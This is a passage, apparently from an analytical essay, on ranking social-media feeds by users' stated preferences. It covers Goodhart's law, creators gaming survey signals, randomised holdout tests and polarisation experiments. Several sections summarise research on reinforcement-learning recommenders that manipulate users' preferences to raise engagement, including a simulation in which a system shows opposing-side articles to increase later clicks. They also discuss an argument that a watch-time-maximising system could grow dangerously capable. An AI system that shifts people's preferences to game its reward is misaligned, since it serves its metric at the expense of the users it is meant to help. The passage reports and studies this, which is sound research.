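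Meta says it combines these requests with everything else it knows about a person's interests, which leaves unclear what happens when the two conflict. Suppose "fewer disaster videos" subtracts 0.3 from the score of every such video, and each one the person watches to the end adds 0.05 to the scores of them all. After the person finishes seven, disaster videos score higher than they did before the request. Facebook's existing "Show less" button also has a weak effect, because it lowers the score of similar posts only temporarily.

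Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, argues that some of a user's instructions should override their later behaviour. In one example, a person reads about a serious illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer request to "show less" can adapt.

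The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues supports this. If a person's reflective self gives the instruction because their impulsive self keeps watching, the instruction is meant to prevent later watching, and treating that watching as a change of mind would defeat its purpose.

There are good reasons not to follow every instruction. People forget old settings, and their interests change. A request can also be as impulsive as a click, for example when someone bans a topic after one annoying post. Topic labels are imperfect, so a ban on disaster videos could hide a useful report about flood insurance. Setting a time limit on instructions and showing people which ones are active would reduce many of these problems. The best response depends on what the person asked for and what they did afterwards.

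| Instruction | Later behaviour | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster videos for a month | Finishes one that a friend sent | Keep the pause |
| No disaster videos for a month | Searches for news of an earthquake | Show the search results but keep the pause on recommendations |
| Fewer disaster videos | Keeps watching them to the end | Ask whether the request still applies |
| More cooking videos | Skips nearly all of them | Ask what kind they had in mind, and show fewer meanwhile |

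A search is better evidence that someone has changed their mind than a finished video is, because the person had to start the search. A request to see more of a topic differs from a request to exclude one because following it uses up space in the feed. Excluding a topic leaves plenty of other videos to show, but continuing to recommend videos that the person always skips helps nobody.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines advise platforms to prioritise children's explicit signals over their behaviour. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that explicit signals include survey answers and chosen topics. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), platforms should use engagement signals only when this is in the child's best interests, and children should be able to reset their feeds. The guidelines are voluntary, but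 Trattner explains that the Commission considers them when assessing whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors.

For adults, EU law requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't use profiling. Neither rule sets how long a "not interested" instruction must last. Outsiders could test how long one lasts in practice by giving the same instruction from several accounts and recording when the topic comes back.

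Most people will never write an instruction, so the default ranking still matters most. Cunningham and colleagues report that one platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them more prominent, but at most a few percent of users had used them before. Default settings can have a larger effect. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

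Users rarely give explicit instructions about what they want to see, but these can improve the feeds even of people who never give any. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on clicks on the "X" in the corner of posts to predict what people would dislike, and added its predictions to the ranking. Answers to the "worth your time" survey improved by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

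## How ranking by stated preferences can go wrong

A platform that ranks by predicted survey answers will get more favourable answers if its predictions are reasonably accurate, but people may not be better off. For them to benefit, the answers have to be a good sign of value among the few videos that the ranking selects, and a signal that works well on average can fail there.

This is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 in a paper on monetary policy.

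### How selection picks out errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, split a measure into two parts:

measured score = true value + error

A video can rank first because it is good or because a large error raised its score. Neither the quality nor the error has to be extreme for a video to rank first out of ten, but at least one must be for it to rank first out of a million, usually whichever is extreme more often.

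Suppose that videos' measured scores and true values both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.2, the figure one platform gave for its survey predictions. Among a million videos, the highest measured score is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The expected true value of that video is 0.2 × 4.9, or about 1 standard deviation above average, so selecting it still helps, but much less than if the score were accurate. Roughly 166,000 of the million videos have a true value higher than that expected value, and about one time in six the top-scoring video is worse than average.

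The next example keeps the correlation at 0.2 but makes the errors heavy-tailed, so that a few are enormous. A fan campaign or a widely believed hoax could produce such an error. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table shows the expected true value of the top-scoring video, in standard deviations above average.

| Videos to choose from | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
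|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

With ten videos, the kind of error makes little difference. With a million, the error in the winner's score is typically around 300 times the standard deviation of true value, so a video's quality hardly affects whether it wins, and the platform would do about as well by choosing at random.

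El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimisation stops helping and *strong* when it does harm. They proved that when errors in the scores follow a bell curve, the correlation between scores and true values among top-scoring items falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. They also proved that when errors follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution and true values have a fixed maximum, stricter selection first raises the average true value of the chosen items, then lowers it to the level of random choice.

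If errors depend on value, so that the most harmful videos also have the most extreme errors, stricter selection can make the results worse without limit. But if true value has a heavier tail than the errors, because a few videos are extraordinarily good, the top-scoring videos are excellent choices.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb, under which a platform with a correlation of 0.9 shouldn't select more narrowly than the top 49%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is too strict as a general rule. It doesn't fit bell-curve errors, and in one of their own heavy-tailed examples harm began at about one item in 4 million, rather than at one in 256, as the rule would imply. Most of their results also assume that errors are independent of value, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops.

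A platform therefore needs to know how large the errors are in its top videos' scores, which a correlation across all videos won't show. It can check by asking new people about those videos. If their answers are close to the average for all videos, the original high scores were mostly error.

One remedy is to choose at random from the top 1% instead of always taking the highest-ranked video. With a million videos, this lowers the expected value from 0.97 to 0.53 if errors follow a bell curve, but raises it from 0.01 to 0.21 if they are heavy-tailed. Tournesol's limit on each contributor's influence also helps because it removes extreme errors caused by a few people, though it can't remove an error that most contributors share.

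### One question for many values

Answers to a single question such as "should this be widely recommended?" miss every quality that people forget or can't judge. Suppose a video's worth is the sum of its clarity, interest and accuracy, but contributors notice only the first two. Suppose also that accuracy has a correlation of −0.3 with interest, because surprising claims are more often false, and that clarity is unrelated to both. The contributors' answers would then have a high correlation with true worth, 0.78, but the top-scoring video among a million would be about one standard deviation less accurate than average.

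Hoang and colleagues say that many Tournesol contributors may not consider all the side effects of promoting a video to a huge audience. The timeline that Milli and colleagues built from users' answers had one such side effect, because it showed people fewer posts from political opponents.

Ranking by stated preferences may be going wrong if scores on an optional criterion fall among the top-ranked videos while the default score rises. To detect this, a project needs contributors to judge a random sample of those videos on every criterion, because people who choose which optional sliders to fill in may skip the awkward ones. If accuracy is falling, for example, the project can set a minimum score for it.

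### Aspirational and uninformed answers

When asked what they want to watch, people may also describe the person they would like to be. A viewer might ask for lectures and then skip them. A platform can easily see this in its logs, but it can't tell from the skips alone whether the viewer never wanted lectures or wants them but finds it hard to resist something easier.

An answer made up on the spot is not necessarily a bad one. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites psychological research which found that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She realises that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job. The question helped create this preference, yet the preference may be more her own than anything she wanted before.

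A platform could help separate the cases by repeating the question a few weeks later, after showing the person some of what they asked for. If they still want lectures and regret skipping them, the platform has a reason to keep offering some, perhaps shorter ones. If they have changed their mind, it should stop offering them.

Asking again doesn't help with uninformed answers, because a misled viewer will probably give the same answer next month. A platform could instead show a random half of respondents a short, well-sourced correction before asking whether the video was informative. If the two halves answered very differently, that would mean the ordinary answers depend on viewers not knowing the facts in the correction. The ranking should then use the informed answers or an expert check for that subject.

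### Satisfaction now and benefit later

A survey shown right after a video can't measure whether the viewer slept badly or remembered anything the next day. A ranking based on such surveys may favour videos that feel useful over videos that are actually useful.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a related failure. To reduce late-night use, a large short-video platform boosted videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to go to bed. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for randomly chosen users. During the campaign week, these users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

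Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommendation system learned from the campaign. The system had been showing some users little celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it. During the campaign, users responded well to the celebrities, and the system then recommended more content like that. Changes in what people saw after the boost ended fit this explanation.

The study measured use, not survey answers, but asking viewers "did you enjoy this video?" could easily have led to the same mistake. They could truthfully have said yes, and a system trained on those answers would have learned to show them more celebrities at 3 a.m. Luo and colleagues also describe the change as a better match to users' tastes, which is true if one ignores the campaign's purpose.

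A platform can look for this failure by asking some people right after they watch and others the next morning. Where the answers differ, the later ones are usually a better measure of how much people benefited, although people will have forgotten many of the videos. The platform can also keep responses to a wellbeing campaign out of the data used to train the ordinary ranking.

### People who were not asked

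Viewers can enjoy a video that harms someone else. If a video falsely accuses a shopkeeper of fraud and 10,000 people enjoy it, a survey of 200 of those viewers will almost certainly not include the shopkeeper. Tournesol's main question is better in principle because it is about what other people should see, but it still depends on contributors thinking of the shopkeeper.

Political hostility is a harder case because the harm is spread thinly over many people. A hostile feed harms users' political opponents, but nobody surveys those opponents about it. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a field experiment that changed the feeds of 1,256 US users of X. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, reducing posts that expressed partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes changed users' feelings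 towards political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that such a change would normally take about three years.

Other experiments suggest that such effects are often small or absent. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for three months among more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users. The cut had no measurable effect on belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among those who had previously seen the most misinformation. A platform therefore shouldn't assume that every post its critics dislike is doing damage.

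When content could plausibly harm people other than its viewers, the platform has to ask those people too. For example, it could show a sample of posts about a religious group to members of that group who hadn't chosen to see them, and compare their answers with those of the usual viewers. If viewers greatly outnumber the people affected, an average of the two sets of answers would mostly reflect the viewers' opinions. It makes more sense to treat serious harm as a separate criterion with its own limit.

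### Creators adapt to the signal

So far we have assumed a fixed stock of videos, but creators notice what does well and make more of it. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking acts as a selection environment. It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply available to everyone gradually changes.

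This would help explain why experiments on persuasion give mixed results while the risk remains serious. An experiment that changes one person's feed for three months barely changes the supply of posts, so it can't detect a change in what everybody else produces. Clementson's piece is a commentary and doesn't test this idea, but other work supports parts of it. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews evidence that users quickly learn which posts earn likes, and that sharing attention-grabbing content can become a habit even when it is inaccurate. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models how behaviour and ranking influence each other, and finds that giving more weight to likes and reshares increases misinformation in the model.

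A ranking based on survey answers would reward different tricks from one based on engagement. Creators might display a list of references that nobody checks, or end each video by telling viewers how much they have learned. Limits on fake accounts wouldn't prevent this, because real viewers would be giving sincere answers.

Suppose true value and survey error vary equally and independently, so that survey scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true value. A new trick then raises a video's score by 2 standard deviations of true value without improving the video. If a random half of creators use the trick, the correlation falls to 0.58. It falls further if the worse creators use it more. If everyone uses it, the correlation returns to 0.71 and creators have wasted their effort.

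Adapting to a signal can also lead creators to make better videos, if the signal is hard to earn any other way. Ceylan and Wood propose letting people give feedback on trust as well as likes, and say their research found less misinformation with no loss of engagement. Their approach relies on posters adapting to what earns approval.

To check whether creators are making better videos or only learning to score well on the survey, a platform can have experts rate random samples of videos made before and after the new ranking began. If survey scores rise while expert scores stay flat, this suggests that creators have learned to score well without improving their videos. The platform can then change the survey's wording from time to time, or keep some criteria secret and use them only for checking, not for ranking, though these stop being useful once creators work out what they are.

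### Recommendations that change preferences

A recommendation system can also raise satisfaction by changing what satisfies people. If it succeeds, users will report being satisfied in later surveys because their preferences have already changed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a small simulation. Each video is a number, and a user's original taste is 0.2. After each video, the user says whether they would prefer a higher or lower number, and the algorithm adjusts. But what the user has already watched also affects the answer:

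current taste = (*a* × original taste + sum of videos watched) / (*a* + number watched)

where a large *a* means that the user's taste is hard to move. The designers think *a* is 50, but it is really 5. If the user watches 20 videos with a value of 1, the designers expect the taste to move from 0.2 to 0.43. It actually moves to 0.84.

The researchers tried 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed in how strongly they reacted to each answer. The satisfaction that the designers predicted had a correlation of 0.8 with actual satisfaction. The best version scored 56,539 for actual satisfaction, but the version with the highest predicted satisfaction scored only 986, less than 2% as much.

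Those numbers partly reflect the scoring formula, which gives an exact match 1,000 times the reward of a miss by 0.1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice. The example also measures satisfaction by the user's *current* taste, so it doesn't treat the change of taste as a harm, and the simulated failure comes from misjudging how easily people change.

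In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) do take the change in users' preferences into account. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with what the system offers. One recommender maximises engagement at each step. Another plans ahead for the whole session using reinforcement learning, a method that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The researchers scored both by users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

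| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that plans ahead looks best if users judge it at the end and worst if they judge it at the beginning. The penalised version adds the other two scores to its target, which reduces engagement by about 30% but keeps users' preferences much closer to where they started.

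Calculating the penalty requires predicting how people would have changed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of what simulated users saw and chose, and it ranked the two planning recommenders in the right order. But it overestimated the unpenalised one's score by initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real users may be different.

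In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use *user tampering* to mean a system's manipulation of people's opinions as part of a strategy for long-term engagement. By their definition, a system exploits tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change preferences.

In one simulation, a system made 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user clicked on left-wing articles 40% of the time and on the others 10% of the time. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a rate of 75%. The system learned to test the user's leanings first. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them, and switched to left-wing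 articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use this strategy on centrists.

A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. At a 40% click rate, 30 left-wing articles bring 12 clicks. If showing eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that rate to 75%, the system would get 0.8 clicks from those eight and 16.5 from the other 22, which are left-wing, for a total of 17.3. In the simulation the gain was much smaller, since a crude strategy without deliberate tampering received similar rewards. The system still learned to tamper each time the researchers retrained it.

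Replacing clicks with survey answers doesn't remove the incentive to change people's preferences. If people with strong, narrow tastes are easier to satisfy, a system that plans ahead to maximise satisfaction does better by giving people such tastes. A system that only predicts the next survey answer has less incentive to do this, but it can still shift preferences by accident. Carroll and colleagues saw a milder version of the same drift with a recommender that optimised one step at a time.

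The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues provides some evidence from real users. People who moved to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues favoured by Republicans. According to The News Minute, they also followed more right-leaning accounts, and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Following an account is a stated choice, so the feed had altered one of the signals a platform would use to learn what people want. But We Demain's *Algorithme de X* reports no change in party identity and no significant change in hostility towards the other side. Nothing in these results suggests that changing opinions was a goal of X's system.

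A platform could look for preference shifts by comparing similar users who get different rankings. If their stated preferences diverge, the ranking is causing at least some of the change. Deciding whether the change is bad is harder. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system tied to a person's old preferences would serve them badly if they became interested in politics on their own. Random recommendations are also an odd baseline for how preferences develop naturally, since nobody learns about the world from a random sample of videos. The platform could at least show people how their recommendations have changed and ask whether they approve, although the ranking may have influenced their answer too.

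### When several criteria help

Judging videos on several criteria can protect against misleading ones, because a video would have to mislead people in several ways at once. This protection is weaker when ratings on different criteria tend to be wrong about the same videos. Suppose a platform averages ratings on several criteria, each with a correlation of 0.2 with a video's true value, and the errors follow bell curves. The table shows the correlation between the average and true value.

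| Criteria averaged | Unrelated errors | Half of the error variance shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

With ten criteria whose errors are unrelated, the top-ranked video among a million has an expected value 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1 for a single criterion. If half the error variance is shared, this falls to 1.3, and adding more criteria cannot raise the correlation between score and value above 0.28.

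Tournesol's ten criteria probably share a good deal of error because the same volunteers judge all of them. A likeable presenter can improve every score, and a false belief common among contributors will affect both reliability and importance. Ten criteria judged by one group may protect less against such errors than three judgments from different sources, such as a viewer's immediate answer, the same viewer's answer a month later and an expert's check. Carroll and colleagues' penalty works on this principle. Its two standards, initial preferences and random recommendations, are flawed for different reasons (initial preferences are a bad standard when people learn), so a system that does well by both is less likely to be exploiting a flaw in either.

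Averaging the criteria can also lose the protection gained by using several. If errors are heavy-tailed, a video's score on one of ten criteria can be 300 points too high. That raises its average by 30 points, more than enough to rank it above every good video. The median of the ten scores would barely change.

Even without extreme errors, combining several criteria in a fixed sum gives creators a single target again. Brown quotes a simplified ranking formula that adds 10 times the predicted chance of a share and subtracts 10 times the chance that a post is clickbait. A headline that raises both chances by 0.3 leaves the post's score unchanged. Creators can find such trade-offs without knowing the formula, since they can see which posts spread. Requiring a minimum score on a criterion makes these trade-offs harder, as long as that criterion is itself hard to game.

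### Tournesol's data and the risk from powerful AI

Some of Tournesol's founders want to do more than improve YouTube recommendations. Hoang has argued that YouTube's algorithm itself could become dangerous, and in 2021 gave it a high probability of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level ability across tasks, within about ten years.

According to 2019 figures cited by Hoang and colleagues, people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day, 70% of it because of recommendations. They argue that each recommendation has only a weak effect, but slightly influencing billions of people could matter as much as persuading a few leaders. A system that maximises watch time also does better when people become more predictable. It could, for example, show many people a video predicting that a share price will collapse, which would lead them to sell and make the prediction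 come true. If such a system became far more capable, its target would matter a great deal, and Tournesol is an attempt to supply a better one.

When others discussed this argument online, they raised several objections.

- A system trained only to predict past data can't influence those data, so it gains nothing from self-fulfilling predictions. Defenders replied that reinforcement learning rewards a system for the effects of its own actions. Carroll and colleagues cite work on such recommenders at YouTube and Meta.
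- Running a very large model for every recommendation could cost more than the advertising brings in. This objection used the prices of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and the person who made it became less sure while working through the numbers.
- YouTube isn't trying to build AGI, so a company that is trying would probably get there first.
- The algorithm can only choose among existing videos and can't redesign itself. Hoang's answer to the first half was that YouTube has so many videos that one close to whatever the system needs probably exists.

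The third objection is the most damaging to the claim about YouTube. General-purpose AI has since come to YouTube from outside, through the Gemini model behind its Custom Feeds, rather than growing out of the recommendation system. That weakens the original prediction, but a very capable model now helps choose what people watch, which is close to what worried Hoang.

A second argument, which applies beyond YouTube, is that Tournesol's public data could help researchers make AI act on human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes defining those values through preferences as the dominant approach. Researchers who take this approach need data on what people want, and they could use Tournesol's as a benchmark for methods of learning values. The data also contain real mistakes and possibly real attacks, so researchers can test their methods under realistic conditions. Hoang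 and colleagues hope the data will eventually help to train language models too.

This is a reasonable case for using the data in research, but a much weaker one for making Tournesol's scores the target of a powerful system, because every failure in this section would apply and stronger optimisation would make several of them worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that a correlation between a measure and a goal is not a strong argument that maximising the measure is safe. Hoang and colleagues accept that this applies to their own project, and list protecting Tournesol's scores against Goodhart's law as an unsolved problem.

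### Volition learning

*A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment* (2018) proposes learning people's volitions rather than their immediate wants, and calls this the *volition learning* problem. In its example, someone likes to watch cat videos but would rather be a person who prefers mathematics videos. The paper proposes starting from the assumption that what people say when asked is closer to their volition than what can be inferred from their behaviour.

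Tournesol tries to separate considered answers from careless ones by recording how long contributors take and how they move the slider. A model could in principle learn which patterns accompany judgments that people later stand by, and give those judgments more weight. If someone moved the slider immediately and reversed the answer a week later, the first answer would count for less.

There seem to be no published results showing that this works. In 2021 Hoang and colleagues described it as research they hoped to start. Collecting response times doesn't show that they carry the right information. A slow answer can mean careful thought, confusion or an interruption, and an expert may recognise a misleading video in seconds.

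A fair test would be to have contributors repeat some comparisons after rewatching both videos and reading the best objection to each. If response times predicted which answers stayed the same, that would be the first real evidence for the method, though people can also stick to an answer out of stubbornness.

The deeper problem is that nobody can observe a person's true volition to check the model against it. The 2018 paper suggests considering what much more thoughtful versions of ourselves would want. But the further a system moves from what people say they want, the less they can correct it. A platform could justify almost any ranking by claiming that users would approve if they were wiser. Recommendations may also change the reflective preferences that the system is meant to predict.

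Brown accepts the same ideal, which he calls *volitional alignment*, but would leave more of the work to users. He argues for recommenders that people can control and that show why each item was recommended, partly because an unexplained feed can mislead people about who they are. A viewer who keeps seeing gossip may conclude that they are the sort of person who likes gossip. If the system showed that these recommendations were based on two late nights in March, the viewer could decide whether to stop them.

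## Testing whether the new ranking is better

A new ranking can improve the survey answers it was trained to predict and still leave people worse off. Before keeping it, a platform needs to compare it with the old one, and the standard way is a randomised experiment. The platform keeps a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old ranking and moves everyone else to the new one. Elections, holidays and school terms then affect both groups alike, whereas they could skew a comparison between this month and last month.

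Even with random assignment, a new ranking can look better because unhappy users have left. Suppose 90 of 100 users rate the platform 4 out of 5 and the other ten rate it 1, for an average of 3.7. If a new ranking drives those ten away, the average rises to 4, although nobody is happier. The platform therefore has to count the people who left and, if possible, survey them by email.

The two groups also share a platform. If creators respond to the new ranking by making better videos, people in the holdout see those videos too, so the experiment understates the benefit. It likewise understates the harm if creators learn to game the ranking.

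The platform should also measure something that the ranking system didn't learn from, such as the same viewers' opinions a month later or an independent check of the videos' accuracy.

### Two results that reversed

The result of a test can depend on how long it runs. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but recovered within three months and then rose above the holdout group's.

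Facebook ran the opposite experiment, giving a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality terms, such as penalties for clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

The likely explanation is that people change their habits slowly. A reader who clicks on misleading headlines starts opening the app less often only after many disappointments. In an invented example, removing clickbait immediately cuts use per visit by 2%, but visits then grow by 0.5% a month relative to the holdout.

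| Time since the change | Total use compared with the holdout |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | −1.8% |
| 1 month | −1.5% |
| 4 months | 0% |
| 12 months | +4.0% |

A normal launch test of one or two weeks would reject this change.

The public evidence on both cases is limited. The YouTube figures come from an executive quoted in a 2017 book, and the Facebook figures from leaked documents and a journalist's book. Neither account gives the size of the later effect. Facebook also removed several terms at once, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered in the long run. Both companies were also testing quality labels rather than survey answers.

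Early losses don't always reverse, either. When Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the experiment ended. The longer 2020 experiment found an average fall of 20%, so a short test would have shown the fall but badly understated its size.

Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince people that a change that hurts their current metrics will help in two years. Many teams choose the short-term gain because it is easier to measure. Long holdouts can also be bad for the people in them. Facebook, for example, left some users with less protection from clickbait for two years. A platform shouldn't withhold protection from serious harm, such as scams or threats, just to measure its effect.

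### Do surveys improve retention?

In 2024 several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys had shown no such correlation, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on the question.

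Companies have since published three results from live tests.

| Test | Length | Reported effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, satisfaction survey | 7 days | +0.042% and +0.043% in two parts of the service |
| Retentive Relevance (Meta) | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030%, margin of error 0.026 |
| Facebook Reels, interest survey | Not stated | "Improved", with no figure |

The Kuaishou test covered 5.1% of the main traffic and measured retention only seven days ahead. Li and colleagues describe the gains as sustained value for users, which a one-week test can't show. Meta says every use of its interest survey in the Reels ranking improved its most important retention measures. It gives figures for engagement and for a 0.34% fall in rule-breaking content, but not for retention.

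The second test is the most informative because it has a margin of error. The gain is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.4 to 5.6. The published table lists only statistically significant changes, so readers can't tell how many other measures the researchers tried.

In their October 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues claimed "substantial improvements" in retention and a link between people's opinions of content and retention in general. They are more careful in the version published in 2026, where they describe the link as "short-horizon" and say that their results don't establish longer-run value for users.

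There is now some public evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers can slightly increase return visits over a week or two. There seems to be none yet for periods as long as YouTube's three months or Facebook's two years. The YouTube and Facebook cases give some reason to expect that longer tests would show better results.

### Why effects on well-being are hard to detect

Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures, such as well-being and polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A feed is a small part of most people's lives, and well-being varies greatly from person to person for other reasons.

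To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment with two equal groups needs roughly

people per group = 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Researchers can reduce that number by also surveying everyone before the experiment and comparing how much each person's answer changed. If the correlation between the before and after answers is *r*, this multiplies the number of people needed by 2(1 − *r*).

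| Effect (standard deviations) | One survey at the end | Surveys before and after, *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 78 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 1,300 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 4,300 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 31,400 |

These are numbers of completed surveys, so a platform where one person in ten responds has to ask ten times as many.

In 2018 Facebook tested its "meaningful social interactions" ranking by surveying 100,000 people, some of whom had been kept off the new ranking for six months, and found no difference in well-being between the two groups. If the groups were equal in size, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.018 standard deviations, so any true effect was probably very small.

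Narrower questions are better at detecting effects. In a 2018 holdout test, the same ranking change increased by 0.5% the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% without changing general well-being. In another Instagram test, recent product changes made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common. Instagram would have missed this if it had asked only whether people were bullied.

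A null result for individuals doesn't rule out an effect on society through what creators produce, and many publishers report such effects.

### Independent experiments on real feeds

Outside researchers can now run such experiments without a platform's help. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts the feed, sends the posts to a server for re-ranking, and displays them in the new order.

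Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in the 1,256-user experiment mentioned in the previous section (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged any that expressed at least four. After a three-day baseline, the extension changed the feeds for a week.

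One experiment, with 727 people, moved flagged posts far down the treated group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. Treated participants then felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added flagged posts, and feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). The opposite results make chance a less likely explanation, although both intervals come close to zero. People also reported less anger while scrolling when they saw fewer flagged posts, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

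The researchers found no significant effect on engagement, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop. Participants with fewer flagged posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, a fall of about 16%. A platform would want to know whether that fall was due to chance.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and longer experiment. They assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the same election. Two alternatives moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts predicted to interest both sides. The fifth added news from 95 credible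 and politically varied sources.

| Outcome, all five alternatives together | Effect |
|---|---|
| Polarisation index | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap between feelings for own and other party | −1.5 points out of 100 |
| Reported experience on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
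| Well-being, news knowledge, support for partisan violence | No significant effect |

The researchers estimate that the 1.5-point change would undo about two and a half years of the average rise in US polarisation. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own party rather than warmer towards the other. It isn't directly comparable with the 2.11-degree change on X, which covers only feelings towards the other party.

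The polarisation result is fairly weak evidence by itself. The researchers specified ten main outcomes in advance. If these outcomes were independent and none had really changed, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's summary for general readers, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, also reports that the short surveys inside the feed showed no effects. But all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, and the experiment on X also supports the result.

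That summary's title is too strong for Facebook. If someone spends 30 minutes a day there, losing 0.37 minutes is a fall of 1.2%, about twice the size of Kuaishou's gain in watch time. The increase on X does show that a platform's existing ranking doesn't always maximise use.

The conflict between reducing polarisation and preserving reported experience matters most for ranking by stated preferences. Adding news reduced polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations, the most of the five changes, but also had the largest negative effect on reported experience (−0.068). A platform that judged it by asking people about their experience would have rejected it. The conflict may be avoidable, because moving constructive posts up and outrage down reduced polarisation by almost as much (0.042) with no significant loss of reported experience.

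Both experiments probably understate what a platform could achieve. The larger one couldn't change feeds in mobile apps, where most social media use takes place, and neither could change what other people posted. Neither tested a ranking built from users' own judgments of content, so they are more useful as guides to running such a test than as evidence of how Tournesol's scores or a satisfaction survey would perform.

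### A worked test plan

A video platform might want its ranking to include predicted answers to "Should this video be recommended more widely?" To test this, it could randomly assign 400,000 users to each of four groups for a year. The first group would keep the old ranking, and the other three would have the prediction added with a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2, respectively.

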